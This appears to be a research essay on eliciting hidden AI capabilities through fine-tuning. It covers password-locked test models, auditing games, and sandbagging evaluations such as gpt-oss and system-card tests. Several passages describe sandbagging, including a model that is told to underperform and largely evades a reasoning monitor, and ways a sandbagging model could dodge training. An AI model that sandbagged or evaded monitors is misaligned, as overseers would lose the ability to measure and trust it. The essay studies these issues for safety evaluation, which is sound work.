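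The evaluator would need a different measure for reinforcement learning, because Donoway and colleagues define EDL only for supervised fine-tuning. Morris and colleagues argue that the useful information in reinforcement learning is entirely in the rewards. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per attempt, and much less if the model nearly always fails. At a success rate of one in 1,000, a thousand rewards carry about 11 bits in total. A large gain on new tasks after so little information would be good evidence of elicitation, although a model with so few successes might not improve at all.

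Testing the trained agents would probably take more compute than training them. Kane and colleagues' experiments took about 541 GPU-hours in total. One real and two control trainings at each of six parameter fractions would produce 18 agents. Running each agent once on the 22 MLE-bench Lite tasks, for 24 hours per task, would take about 9,500 hours of agent time. An evaluator could use short tasks to find the most informative fractions, then run the long tasks only at those fractions.

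## Trying the method on models whose abilities are known

When an ordinary model's score rises after a little training, nobody knows for certain whether the model already had the ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by building models whose abilities they know and testing the elicitation method on those. A good method should recover an ability the researchers have hidden, and it shouldn't produce one they know is absent.

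False alarms and missed skills both make a method less reliable. Suppose a method raises the scores of 90% of the models that hide a skill, but also of 30% of the models that lack it. If half of the models an evaluator tests hide the skill, a model whose score rises has a 75% chance of having hidden it. If only one model in ten hides the skill, that chance falls to 25%. Reducing the false alarms from 30% to 3% would raise it to 77%. If a method often misses hidden skills, an unchanged score is only weak evidence that the skill is absent.

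### Hiding an ability behind a password

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* introduced the most widely used test models in 2024. The researchers trained a model on two sets of examples:

D = {(*x*, weak(*x*))} ∪ {(password + *x* + password, strong(*x*))}

Here *x* is a problem, and weak(*x*) and strong(*x*) are the answers of a weak and a strong model. The *password-locked model* gives strong answers if the prompt contains the password and weak ones if it doesn't. For programming problems, the researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter coding model and taught it to imitate Pythia-1B, a much smaller model, whenever the password was missing. They then tried to restore the hidden performance by fine-tuning without the password, using the model's score with the password as the target.

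On programming and mathematics problems, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance if the model trained on it many times. Training on 512 demonstrations was not much better than training on four. MMLU, the multiple-choice test, required a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains little information and is easy to memorize.

The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. When the researchers used answers from Llama-7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often scored well below what they achieved with the password. Evaluators who use demonstrations from a model weaker than the one they are testing could therefore underestimate the tested model's abilities, however many demonstrations they use. The researchers point out that Anthropic's tests of Claude 3 for dangerous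 abilities used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

Good demonstrations also failed on one task, explaining the mistake in a faulty program. The locked model had learned its hidden skill partly through a form of reinforcement learning. Imitating the reference explanations didn't bring it back to that level, but imitating demonstrations in the hidden model's own style did.

Unlocking often spread to other tasks. After 512 demonstrations from one branch of mathematics, the model recovered its performance in the other branches too. Training on programming problems could unlock mathematics, and training on mathematics could unlock programming, even when the two had different passwords, although the locks were less secure in models with several passwords. But training on a subject that the researchers had never locked did little to unlock the others. This is a problem for evaluators, who don't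 know in which subjects a model's ability is hidden and may train it on the wrong ones.

The researchers also tried training without demonstrations. In one method, the model attempted 640 problems, trained on 64 of its best answers and repeated the process 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming performance. It worked much less well for mathematics, because a model imitating Pythia-1B solves so few mathematics problems that it produces few correct answers to reward.

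Fine-tuning might be good at removing these locks only because it created them. To check, the researchers trained small models from scratch to apply sequences of simple functions, with the lock in place from the start. Unlocking these models required two to four times as much data as unlocking models locked by fine-tuning, but the total was still small.

### Stronger locks

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues built a second kind of test model using circuit-breaking. Password-locking trains only what the model writes. In the version described in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), circuit-breaking starts with a password-locked model and also trains its internal representations to differ when the password is absent. This extra training should make the ability harder to recover.

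Hofstätter and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning with *activation steering*, which changes the values inside a model while it runs but not its weights. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, while steering failed. On a programming task, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the researchers recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

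Their result for steering may be specific to the steering methods they tried. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that a different steering method matched fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions in eleven password-locked models, and also recovered hidden programming ability in three models specialized for code. A failed attempt at steering or fine-tuning is evidence about that attempt more than about the approach in general.

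A poor test model can also make the results uninformative. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, point out that if a few prompts are enough to recover the ability, a method's success is weak evidence of how it would do on a more capable model. Failure is also weak evidence if the locking has destroyed the ability. They check that the ability remains by looking for correct answers that appear in the model's written reasoning but not in its final response. By their standards, ordinary password-locked models keep the ability, but further training recovers it too easily. The results with one demonstration are therefore only modest evidence that fine-tuning would recover an ability hidden in some other way.

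For research tasks, good demonstrations may not exist. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested whether training can still remove sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) when the supervisor can't fully check the answers. On mathematics, science and programming problems, combining supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning reliably recovered the hidden performance. But as The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes, the tasks were short and had a single step, while a research project has many places to introduce a hard-to-find error.

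### One demonstration in an auditing game

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) also tested honest models in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which makes it possible to look for false alarms. One team prepared five models, and another team had to work out which were hiding abilities. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, were versions of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that imitated the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct when their passwords were missing. Cedar did this on many kinds of task and Oak only on capture-the-flag challenges, in which an agent uses programming tools to find hidden text. The testers also had the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as an honest reference model.

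For each test, the testers trained the model under examination many times on one successful attempt by a Claude model and kept the version with the largest gain. The table gives the main results, including some from analysis after the game.

| Model | What it hides | Subject of the one demonstration | Subject of the test | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oak | Capture-the-flag ability | Capture-the-flag | Capture-the-flag | 35 |
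| Oak | Capture-the-flag ability | General reasoning | Capture-the-flag | 0 |
| Cedar | Ability on many tasks | Graduate-level science | Capture-the-flag | 17 |
| Baobab | Nothing | Graduate-level science | Graduate-level science | 10 |
| Reference model | Nothing | General reasoning | General reasoning | 10 |
| Reference model | Nothing | Programming | General reasoning | 10 |

A demonstration of the right task restored the full hidden performance of both Cedar and Oak. But it raised Oak's capture-the-flag score by 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13, so an evaluator who took the gain from the demonstration as the amount of hidden ability would have overestimated it by a factor of nearly three.

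Several things could explain the difference. Oak may have learned something about using the tools from the demonstration, or the password may not have unlocked all of Oak's abilities. The testers also chose the best version by its score on the evaluation itself, which favors lucky results.

The two honest models in the table each gained 10 points. Taylor and colleagues treat these gains as false positives, which is right if the aim is to catch deliberate hiding. But an honest model may perform below its ability for ordinary reasons, such as misunderstanding the instructions, so the training may have correctly elicited an ability that nobody had hidden. The game can't show whether this happened, because the researchers knew that Baobab wasn't sandbagging but didn't know the best it could do.

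A test on tic-tac-toe gives a clearer example of a misleading gain. One demonstration brought most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always made the same replies, so a model could succeed by copying the demonstrated moves without getting any better at the game.

Oak's results fit the earlier finding about subjects that were never locked. Training on general reasoning, which Oak wasn't hiding, had no effect on its capture-the-flag score. Cedar, which hid its ability broadly, usually improved on other subjects when it was trained on one. During the game, the testers ran out of time to train Oak on a capture-the-flag demonstration and wrongly classified Oak as honest. They judged only two of the five models correctly, even after they were allowed to use training.

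Taylor and colleagues warn that models with artificial locks may be easier to unlock than models that decide for themselves when to underperform. Both of their hidden-ability models came from the same Llama model, and every task had a clear right answer. They think it may be impossible to produce a perfect demonstration of open-ended work such as research. An evaluator could use reinforcement learning instead, as long as somebody can judge the quality of the work. But if a model avoids good work consistently enough, there will be nothing to reward during training.

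### When the layout of the prompt matters

In all of these experiments, the researchers trained and tested models with prompts they considered reasonable. Theodore Chapman argued in *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) that a model's score after fine-tuning in one format is not a limit on what it could achieve with the same information arranged differently. His post originally had a broader title, "Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation".

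Chapman asked GPT-3.5 for the next move at random points in recorded chess games. Some prompts gave all the moves so far in one block, in standard chess notation. Others split the same moves into alternating messages from the user and the assistant. Before fine-tuning, the prompts that nearly always produced something resembling a chess move had illegal-move rates ranging from about 5% to just over 25%.

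He then fine-tuned a copy of the model for each prompt. The copies that saw the game in one block became very similar to one another, and small changes in the wording of their instructions no longer mattered much. The copies that saw alternating messages still made clearly more illegal moves. The difference in the quality of the legal moves was less clear.

In effect, this is a calibration test with the better layout in place of the password. With the block format, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 could usually find a legal move. Fine-tuning with alternating messages didn't bring out that ability as fully, so an evaluator who had tried only that format would have underestimated the model.

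Fabien Roger, who had worked on the password-locked models, replied that Chapman might not have trained the model enough. He asked how many examples, training settings and repeated runs Chapman had used, since any of them could change the result. He also suspected that the effect was specific to GPT-3.5 and chess, because the model had probably seen a huge number of games in the notation that worked best. He suggested the narrower title that the post now has. Another commenter agreed that a single fine-tuning run can't establish an upper limit on a model's abilities, but thought that a serious effort at fine-tuning might still bring out abilities more efficiently than a serious effort at prompting.

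The narrower title fits the evidence better. Later work supports the idea that chat formatting hides chess ability. Simon Willison (2024) describes experiments in which GPT-4o played almost as well as an older OpenAI model that continues plain text, after the prompts included three examples and told it to repeat all the earlier moves before choosing the next one. But these experiments used a different model from Chapman's, and they revealed the ability through prompting.

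Chapman's follow-up, *Thoughts on the nature of capability elicitation via fine-tuning*, moved away from chess. He trained GPT-4o-mini to classify 256 tweets as positive or negative without telling it what the task was. The copies used different pairs of labels:

- "1" for positive and "0" for negative
- "Positive" and "Negative"
- "0" for positive and "1" for negative
- "Horizontal" for positive and "Vertical" for negative

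Every version still worked when he translated the tweets into French. But when he asked for the opposite of the usual answer, only copies trained with the first two label pairs ever gave it. The choice of labels therefore affected how far the training carried over, even though all the datasets contained the same information.

Chapman hoped to use this effect to overturn a past evaluation of a real model, but reported that he had not managed to. His argument is a good reason to try several formats, but it doesn't show that published evaluations are badly wrong. Fine-tuning can also fail, for more ordinary reasons, to give the upper limit on ability that a safety argument may need. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* mentions that a model may do better with its own inhuman strategies than by imitating people, or may need more examples than the evaluator has.

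### A two-model test for research agents

An evaluator could calibrate a fine-tuning method for research agents with two copies of the same model, one with a hidden research skill and one without it. The evaluator would need to know that the second copy lacks the skill. Kane and colleagues' limited-parameter fine-tuning also relies on control models, but they could only assume that those models lacked the behaviour.

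It would be safer to invent a skill that no model could have learned than to make the unskilled copy by deleting an existing skill, because techniques meant to remove abilities often only hide them. For example, the evaluator could write a simulator of machine learning experiments in which training runs fail because of one of eight faults. Made-up rules determine what measurements each fault produces. The agent has to choose experiments, interpret the results and name the fault.

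1. Train one copy on the simulator until it can diagnose all eight faults in new cases. Give the other copy the same number of exercises, but change the rules at random in every exercise so that there is nothing lasting to learn.
2. Train both copies to imitate the same weak agent unless the prompt contains a password. Check that their scores match without the password and that only the skilled copy does well with it.
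3. Fine-tune both copies without the password, using the method under test and the same demonstrations. The demonstrations cover only four of the faults.
4. Test both copies on the other four faults, once in the training format and once with different commands and a different layout.

The last two steps keep the demonstrations from supplying the answers, but the demonstrations can still help the unskilled copy a little. If it guesses among eight faults at first, it will be right 12.5% of the time. After learning to recognise the four demonstrated faults, it can rule them out and guess among the other four, which raises its score to 25%.

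Suppose the skilled copy scores 80% with the password. The table shows what different results would mean.

| Skilled copy after training | Unskilled copy after training | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 25% | The method recovers most of the hidden skill and doesn't create it |
| 75% | 70% | The training or the test supplies the skill, so a gain is not evidence that a model already had it |
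| 20% | 20% | The method misses the hidden skill, so a low score on a real model is little reassurance |
| 95% | 25% | The method detects the skill but may exaggerate it, as with Oak |
| 75% in the training format, 25% in the other | 25% in both | The method recovers the skill only in a familiar format |

In the first row, the skilled copy gains 62.5 points, but the unskilled copy gains 12.5 points from the same demonstrations. An evaluator who tested only the skilled copy would wrongly credit all 62.5 points to the hidden skill.

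One pair of models isn't enough to estimate either error rate. Even if the method produced no false alarms on ten unskilled copies, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. It would take about 60 copies without a false alarm to bring that limit below 5%. The copies should come from different starting models and involve different invented skills, since ten nearly identical copies would tend to succeed or fail together. The evaluator should also vary the locks by using some circuit-broken models and some that hide the skill only on certain tasks.

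The choice of lock would matter especially for a method like Cai, Saeidi and Behl's, which trains a model on thousands of GPT-5's attempts at ordinary research tasks, none of which would involve the invented simulator. If the lock also covered ordinary research tasks, this training might remove it everywhere, as training on one subject often did for Cedar. If it covered only the simulator, the skill would probably stay hidden, judging by the results for Oak, and the evaluator would have to add demonstrations of the simulator to find it.

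## What a fine-tuned score supports in a safety assessment

An assessor may want to know what a model will do as deployed, what someone could make it do with modest training, or whether it can do research in general. A fine-tuned score is relevant to all three questions, but how much it counts depends on why fine-tuning raised the score.

| What the assessor wants to know | Elicited gain | Taught gain | Gain tied to the format |
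|---|---|---|---|
| What the model will do as deployed | A warning, since a user's prompt might bring out the same ability | Doesn't count | Doesn't count |
| What someone could make it do with modest training | Counts | Counts if that person could afford the training | Counts only if the harmful task has the same format |
| Whether it can do research in general | Counts if it appears on varied tasks | Counts for the trained model, as far as the gain transfers | Doesn't count |

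The difference between elicitation and teaching matters least when the question is what a model could do after modest training, because anyone who can train a model can also teach it new skills. The cost of the training matters more. Suppose two models both reach 50% on held-out research tasks, one after $2,000 of training and the other after $2 million. If someone might steal the weights, the first model is the more urgent problem, even if its training taught the skill and the other model's training only elicited it.

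To repeat Cai and colleagues' training of Qwen3-4B, a thief would need access to GPT-5 or a similar model to produce the training examples. But a thief with that access could use GPT-5 for the research itself. Training the smaller model would add much risk only if GPT-5 refused the work or its developer was likely to notice.

Benchmark-specific training can produce a real gain in general research ability, but the higher score describes only the trained model. To count as general, the gain must also appear on unfamiliar kinds of work, though the transfer studies found their clearest gains on new Kaggle contests.

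### Prompting or fine-tuning

Redwood Research defines a capability evaluation as one that puts an upper limit on the score a model would get on some measure of risk, such as the number of hidden security flaws it inserts into a company's code each month. Evaluators usually can't measure the risk directly, so they choose a similar task, elicit the best performance they can and extrapolate from it.

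One purpose elicitation can serve here is to anticipate what people might do with the model. Testers stand in for the attackers, so their results set a credible upper limit on what attackers could achieve if the testers have more labour and skill. A hundred full-time contractors probably outmatch any likely group of lone terrorists, but not the whole community of researchers who might improve a model after its release. If the weights stay secure, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve.

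The other purpose is to anticipate what the model itself might do in deployment after underperforming on the tests. Redwood compares two methods for this.

The method that takes fewer resources is to prompt a *helpful-only model*, a version trained to comply with every request, including dangerous ones. Evaluators first list the reasons why the model might underperform. It might sandbag, avoid harmful tasks or imitate a less capable person. Most of these behaviors would also appear during the helpful-only training, which would remove them. The main remaining risk is that the model sandbags only on a few important tasks, and evaluators have to argue separately that this is unlikely.

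Assessors could argue that a model isn't sandbagging because it is unable to work out how to, because its scores follow the trend of earlier models, or because it does well on easy problems and badly on hard ones, as expected. A model that sandbags on only a few tasks will tend to have odd-looking scores. If it sandbags on many, ordinary training will probably remove the behavior. This reasoning is weaker for abilities that nobody knows how to predict, because a low score wouldn't look odd.

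The argument that models are unable to sandbag has also become much weaker since Redwood made it, when models could barely reason about sandbagging. In tests described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), researchers told Astra to underperform on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its sandbagged answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it would choose to sandbag, but evaluators can't assume that it is unable to.

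The second method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. The argument for it rests on three claims:

1. If the model underperforms on the test tasks, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. The training penalizes underperformance.
3. Training that penalizes underperformance removes it.

The claim about the training tasks can fail when there are few of them. If evaluators randomly divide ten tasks into two sets of five and the model sandbags on only one task, that task has a 50% chance of landing in the test set, where training would never penalize the sandbagging. A model may also recognize text that it didn't write, so it could imitate demonstrations well during training and still underperform when it writes its own answers.

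The training can't penalize underperformance if the graders don't recognise good work. Redwood notes that people can partly make up for this by spending a week judging something an agent did in five minutes. Even a good grader won't help in reinforcement learning if the model avoids the methods that would earn high rewards, but people could then suggest a method and check that the model carries it out competently.

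Trials on models with known hidden skills can't show whether a method misses an ability that nobody has found a way to bring out.

### Whether fine-tuning should be routine

Steven Adler argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that developers underestimate the risks if they don't test specially trained versions. A reply to his post adds that some companies already have specialized versions for internal use but don't seem to test those either. Models with private weights also need such tests, because many developers let customers fine-tune them through an online service.

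The main objection is that almost any model can pass almost any test with enough training, so a high score no longer distinguishes a dangerous model from a harmless one. Redwood gives the example of a test for whether a model can misbehave whenever the year 2024 appears in its prompt. Even GPT-2, a very weak model from 2019, could probably learn to do this. Evaluators can make the training tasks less similar to the test tasks, but then a model that sandbags only on the test tasks may go undetected.

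This objection is valid for training on the test tasks or close copies of them, but it is too strong for difficult held-out tasks, on which even expensive training can fail. It is also a better argument for limiting the training than for omitting it. If the concern is a thief with $100,000 to spend, the evaluator can spend about that much on training and also report scores from smaller budgets.

### The tests of gpt-oss

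OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, whose weights it released in August 2025, are one example of training to match an attacker's budget. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), a rigorous assessment of such a release should cover the ways an attacker could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the larger version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars who couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

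The researchers first trained a version that no longer refused harmful requests, then tried to improve its skills. This order matters because the released model had scored zero on one biology test by refusing to answer. If they had compared the final model only with the released one, they could have mistaken its willingness to answer for new knowledge. The final model improved substantially on several biology tests, but it remained below human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even after training aimed at that skill.

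For cybersecurity, the researchers divided the tasks much as METR recommends. They trained the model on 264 easier or unclassified capture-the-flag challenges, used a separate benchmark to decide when to stop training, and kept professional-level challenges for the final test. They also blocked websites with published solutions.

The training improved performance on the professional challenges only slightly, by an amount small enough to be chance. On five longer exercises in simulated computer networks, none of the models succeeded without hints. Imitating a stronger model's successful attempts and choosing the best of several proposed actions didn't help much either. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them at least once.

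Most of the remaining failures had little to do with cybersecurity. The model managed its time badly, misused tools and gave up on promising approaches. Its earlier agent training was extensive, which may be why a little more didn't help.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach the company's "High" level of danger in either field. The researchers did not fine-tune it for AI research. They considered it far from the High level for self-improvement and thought some extra training was unlikely to change that. The cybersecurity results give this view some support, but they don't replace a test on research tasks. The researchers also acknowledged that larger training sets or better scaffolds might have produced higher scores.

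METR (2025) reviewed the methods before the release and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. One was to report which failures came from refusals and which from a lack of ability. Another was to state what skills, data and computing power the imagined attacker had. OpenAI says it adopted nine, although METR's table lists eight as adopted.

METR remained concerned that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to a confidential draft, and it says the removal did not change its conclusions.

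### What developers do for AI research

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), evaluators try harder to elicit dangerous abilities from a model when attackers are likely to have more access to it. The framework gives the example of fine-tuning a model if the company plans to release the weights. It treats any single measurement as a lower limit on the model's abilities, because elicitation methods keep improving.

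That rule makes less sense for AI research than for weapons. A model reaches the High level for self-improvement if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI's own staff would use the model this way, and they have the weights, so they can train it for their work whether or not outsiders can. This is a strong reason to fine-tune a model before testing it for self-improvement, even if it will stay closed.

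OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on five kinds of research work:

- finding bugs in 41 of the company's own research experiments
- writing fast low-level code for its hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving small open-weight models within five hours
- solving 72 Kaggle-style problems, many of them from 2025 and 2026

Astra solved 78% of the debugging tasks, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days, and OpenAI placed it below the High level. OpenAI says its elicitation methods include scaffolding and prompting, and warns that fine-tuning could reveal more capability. In describing the five research tests, it mentions no special training for them.

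Benchmark-specific training might not add much if Astra's ordinary training already included many similar tasks. But then its ordinary scores would partly reflect practice on that kind of task, and a reader would need to know how similar the training tasks were to the benchmark.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 also includes tests of automated AI research. In a later card, Anthropic reports testing a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 on political influence campaigns. Helpful-only training removes refusals, so that test is not evidence that Anthropic trains models on research tasks before measuring their research ability.

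Anthropic also searched 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests of Claude Opus 4.6 for refusals and sandbagging, according to a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*. The transcripts came from partially trained versions and the final model. Such a search can reveal a model that openly reasons about underperforming, but it would miss one that lacked practice with the tools.

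In *Claude Opus 4.5*, Zvi writes that Google published a brief overview of Gemini 3 Pro that withheld the results of many tests, and that Anthropic withheld some results too. If a company doesn't publish a result, outsiders can't judge whether fine-tuning would have changed it.

### From benchmarks to open-ended research

*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* argues that benchmarks can overstate or understate what a model does in practice, partly because they favor tasks that are easy to grade and optimize for. A Kaggle contest supplies the question, the data and the measure of success, whereas a researcher often has to choose all three.

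In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work of this kind, using the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of a language model's personas. The other was how to detect when data don't fit the assumptions of a model for tabular data. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use and additional computing power for experiments. It could search the web, but the original answers weren't online.

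The agents reviewed the literature, repaired computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. People helped only with logistics, such as a bug in the scaffold, and later asked for a more readable draft. But the researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both results, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches, but the agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulties. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours and wrote a paper arguing that no method of that kind would work. One author called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed tests.

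AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same problems. Over fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents mostly added caveats to their papers instead of starting again. Both final papers were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer recognises good research or would reject everything. It is therefore unclear whether such a reviewer could provide the reward for training better researchers.

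Both agents also spent less than half of their $3,000. METR might call this a spurious failure, since a reminder could fix it. The researchers repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, which restarted the agent whenever it stopped early. This agent spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days but still made no original contribution, so underspending was probably not the main problem.

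This is good evidence that an agent can do the engineering for a research project without doing the research well, but weaker evidence about how common such failures are. There were only two projects, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. The original researchers had months, and nobody tested what a person could do in six days. Some members of the core team disclose that they were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

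The experiment also didn't include a fine-tuned model, and stronger models have appeared since. Training might teach an agent to explore for longer or to abandon a bad approach. An evaluator could test this by giving a model new, unpublished questions before and after training. If its Kaggle score doubled but experts still rejected its papers for the same reasons, the gain would be weak evidence of general research ability.

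Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5, was unavailable for the experiment because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. Further training might restore some of those abilities, so a low score for the deployed model would be a poor guide to what someone with its weights could do.

### What a report should disclose

A report on a fine-tuned evaluation should include enough for readers to work out which of the assessor's questions the score answers:

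- **The purpose of the test and the assumed attacker.** Without the attacker's budget, skills and data, readers can't tell whether the training was too weak or unrealistically strong.
- **What the training supplied.** The source and number of examples, the use of a stronger teacher and the total cost show who could repeat the training and how much it could have taught.
- **Results before the training.** The starting model should have the same scaffold, time and number of attempts, with a separate result after removing refusals. Otherwise, a better scaffold or greater willingness to answer can look like an effect of training.
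- **The separation of training and test tasks.** Readers need to know how the tasks differ, what checks for leaks the evaluators made, and whether they used test scores to choose the final version, which would favor lucky results.
- **Results by task and format.** Separate figures for valid submissions and for at least one unfamiliar format can expose a gain that comes mostly from learning the benchmark's rules.
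- **Controls and remaining failures.** Trials on models with known skills show how far to trust a low score. Transcripts of failures help readers judge whether a little more effort would have fixed them.
- **The threshold for concern, set before the test.** An evaluator who chooses it afterwards can make almost any score look safe or dangerous.
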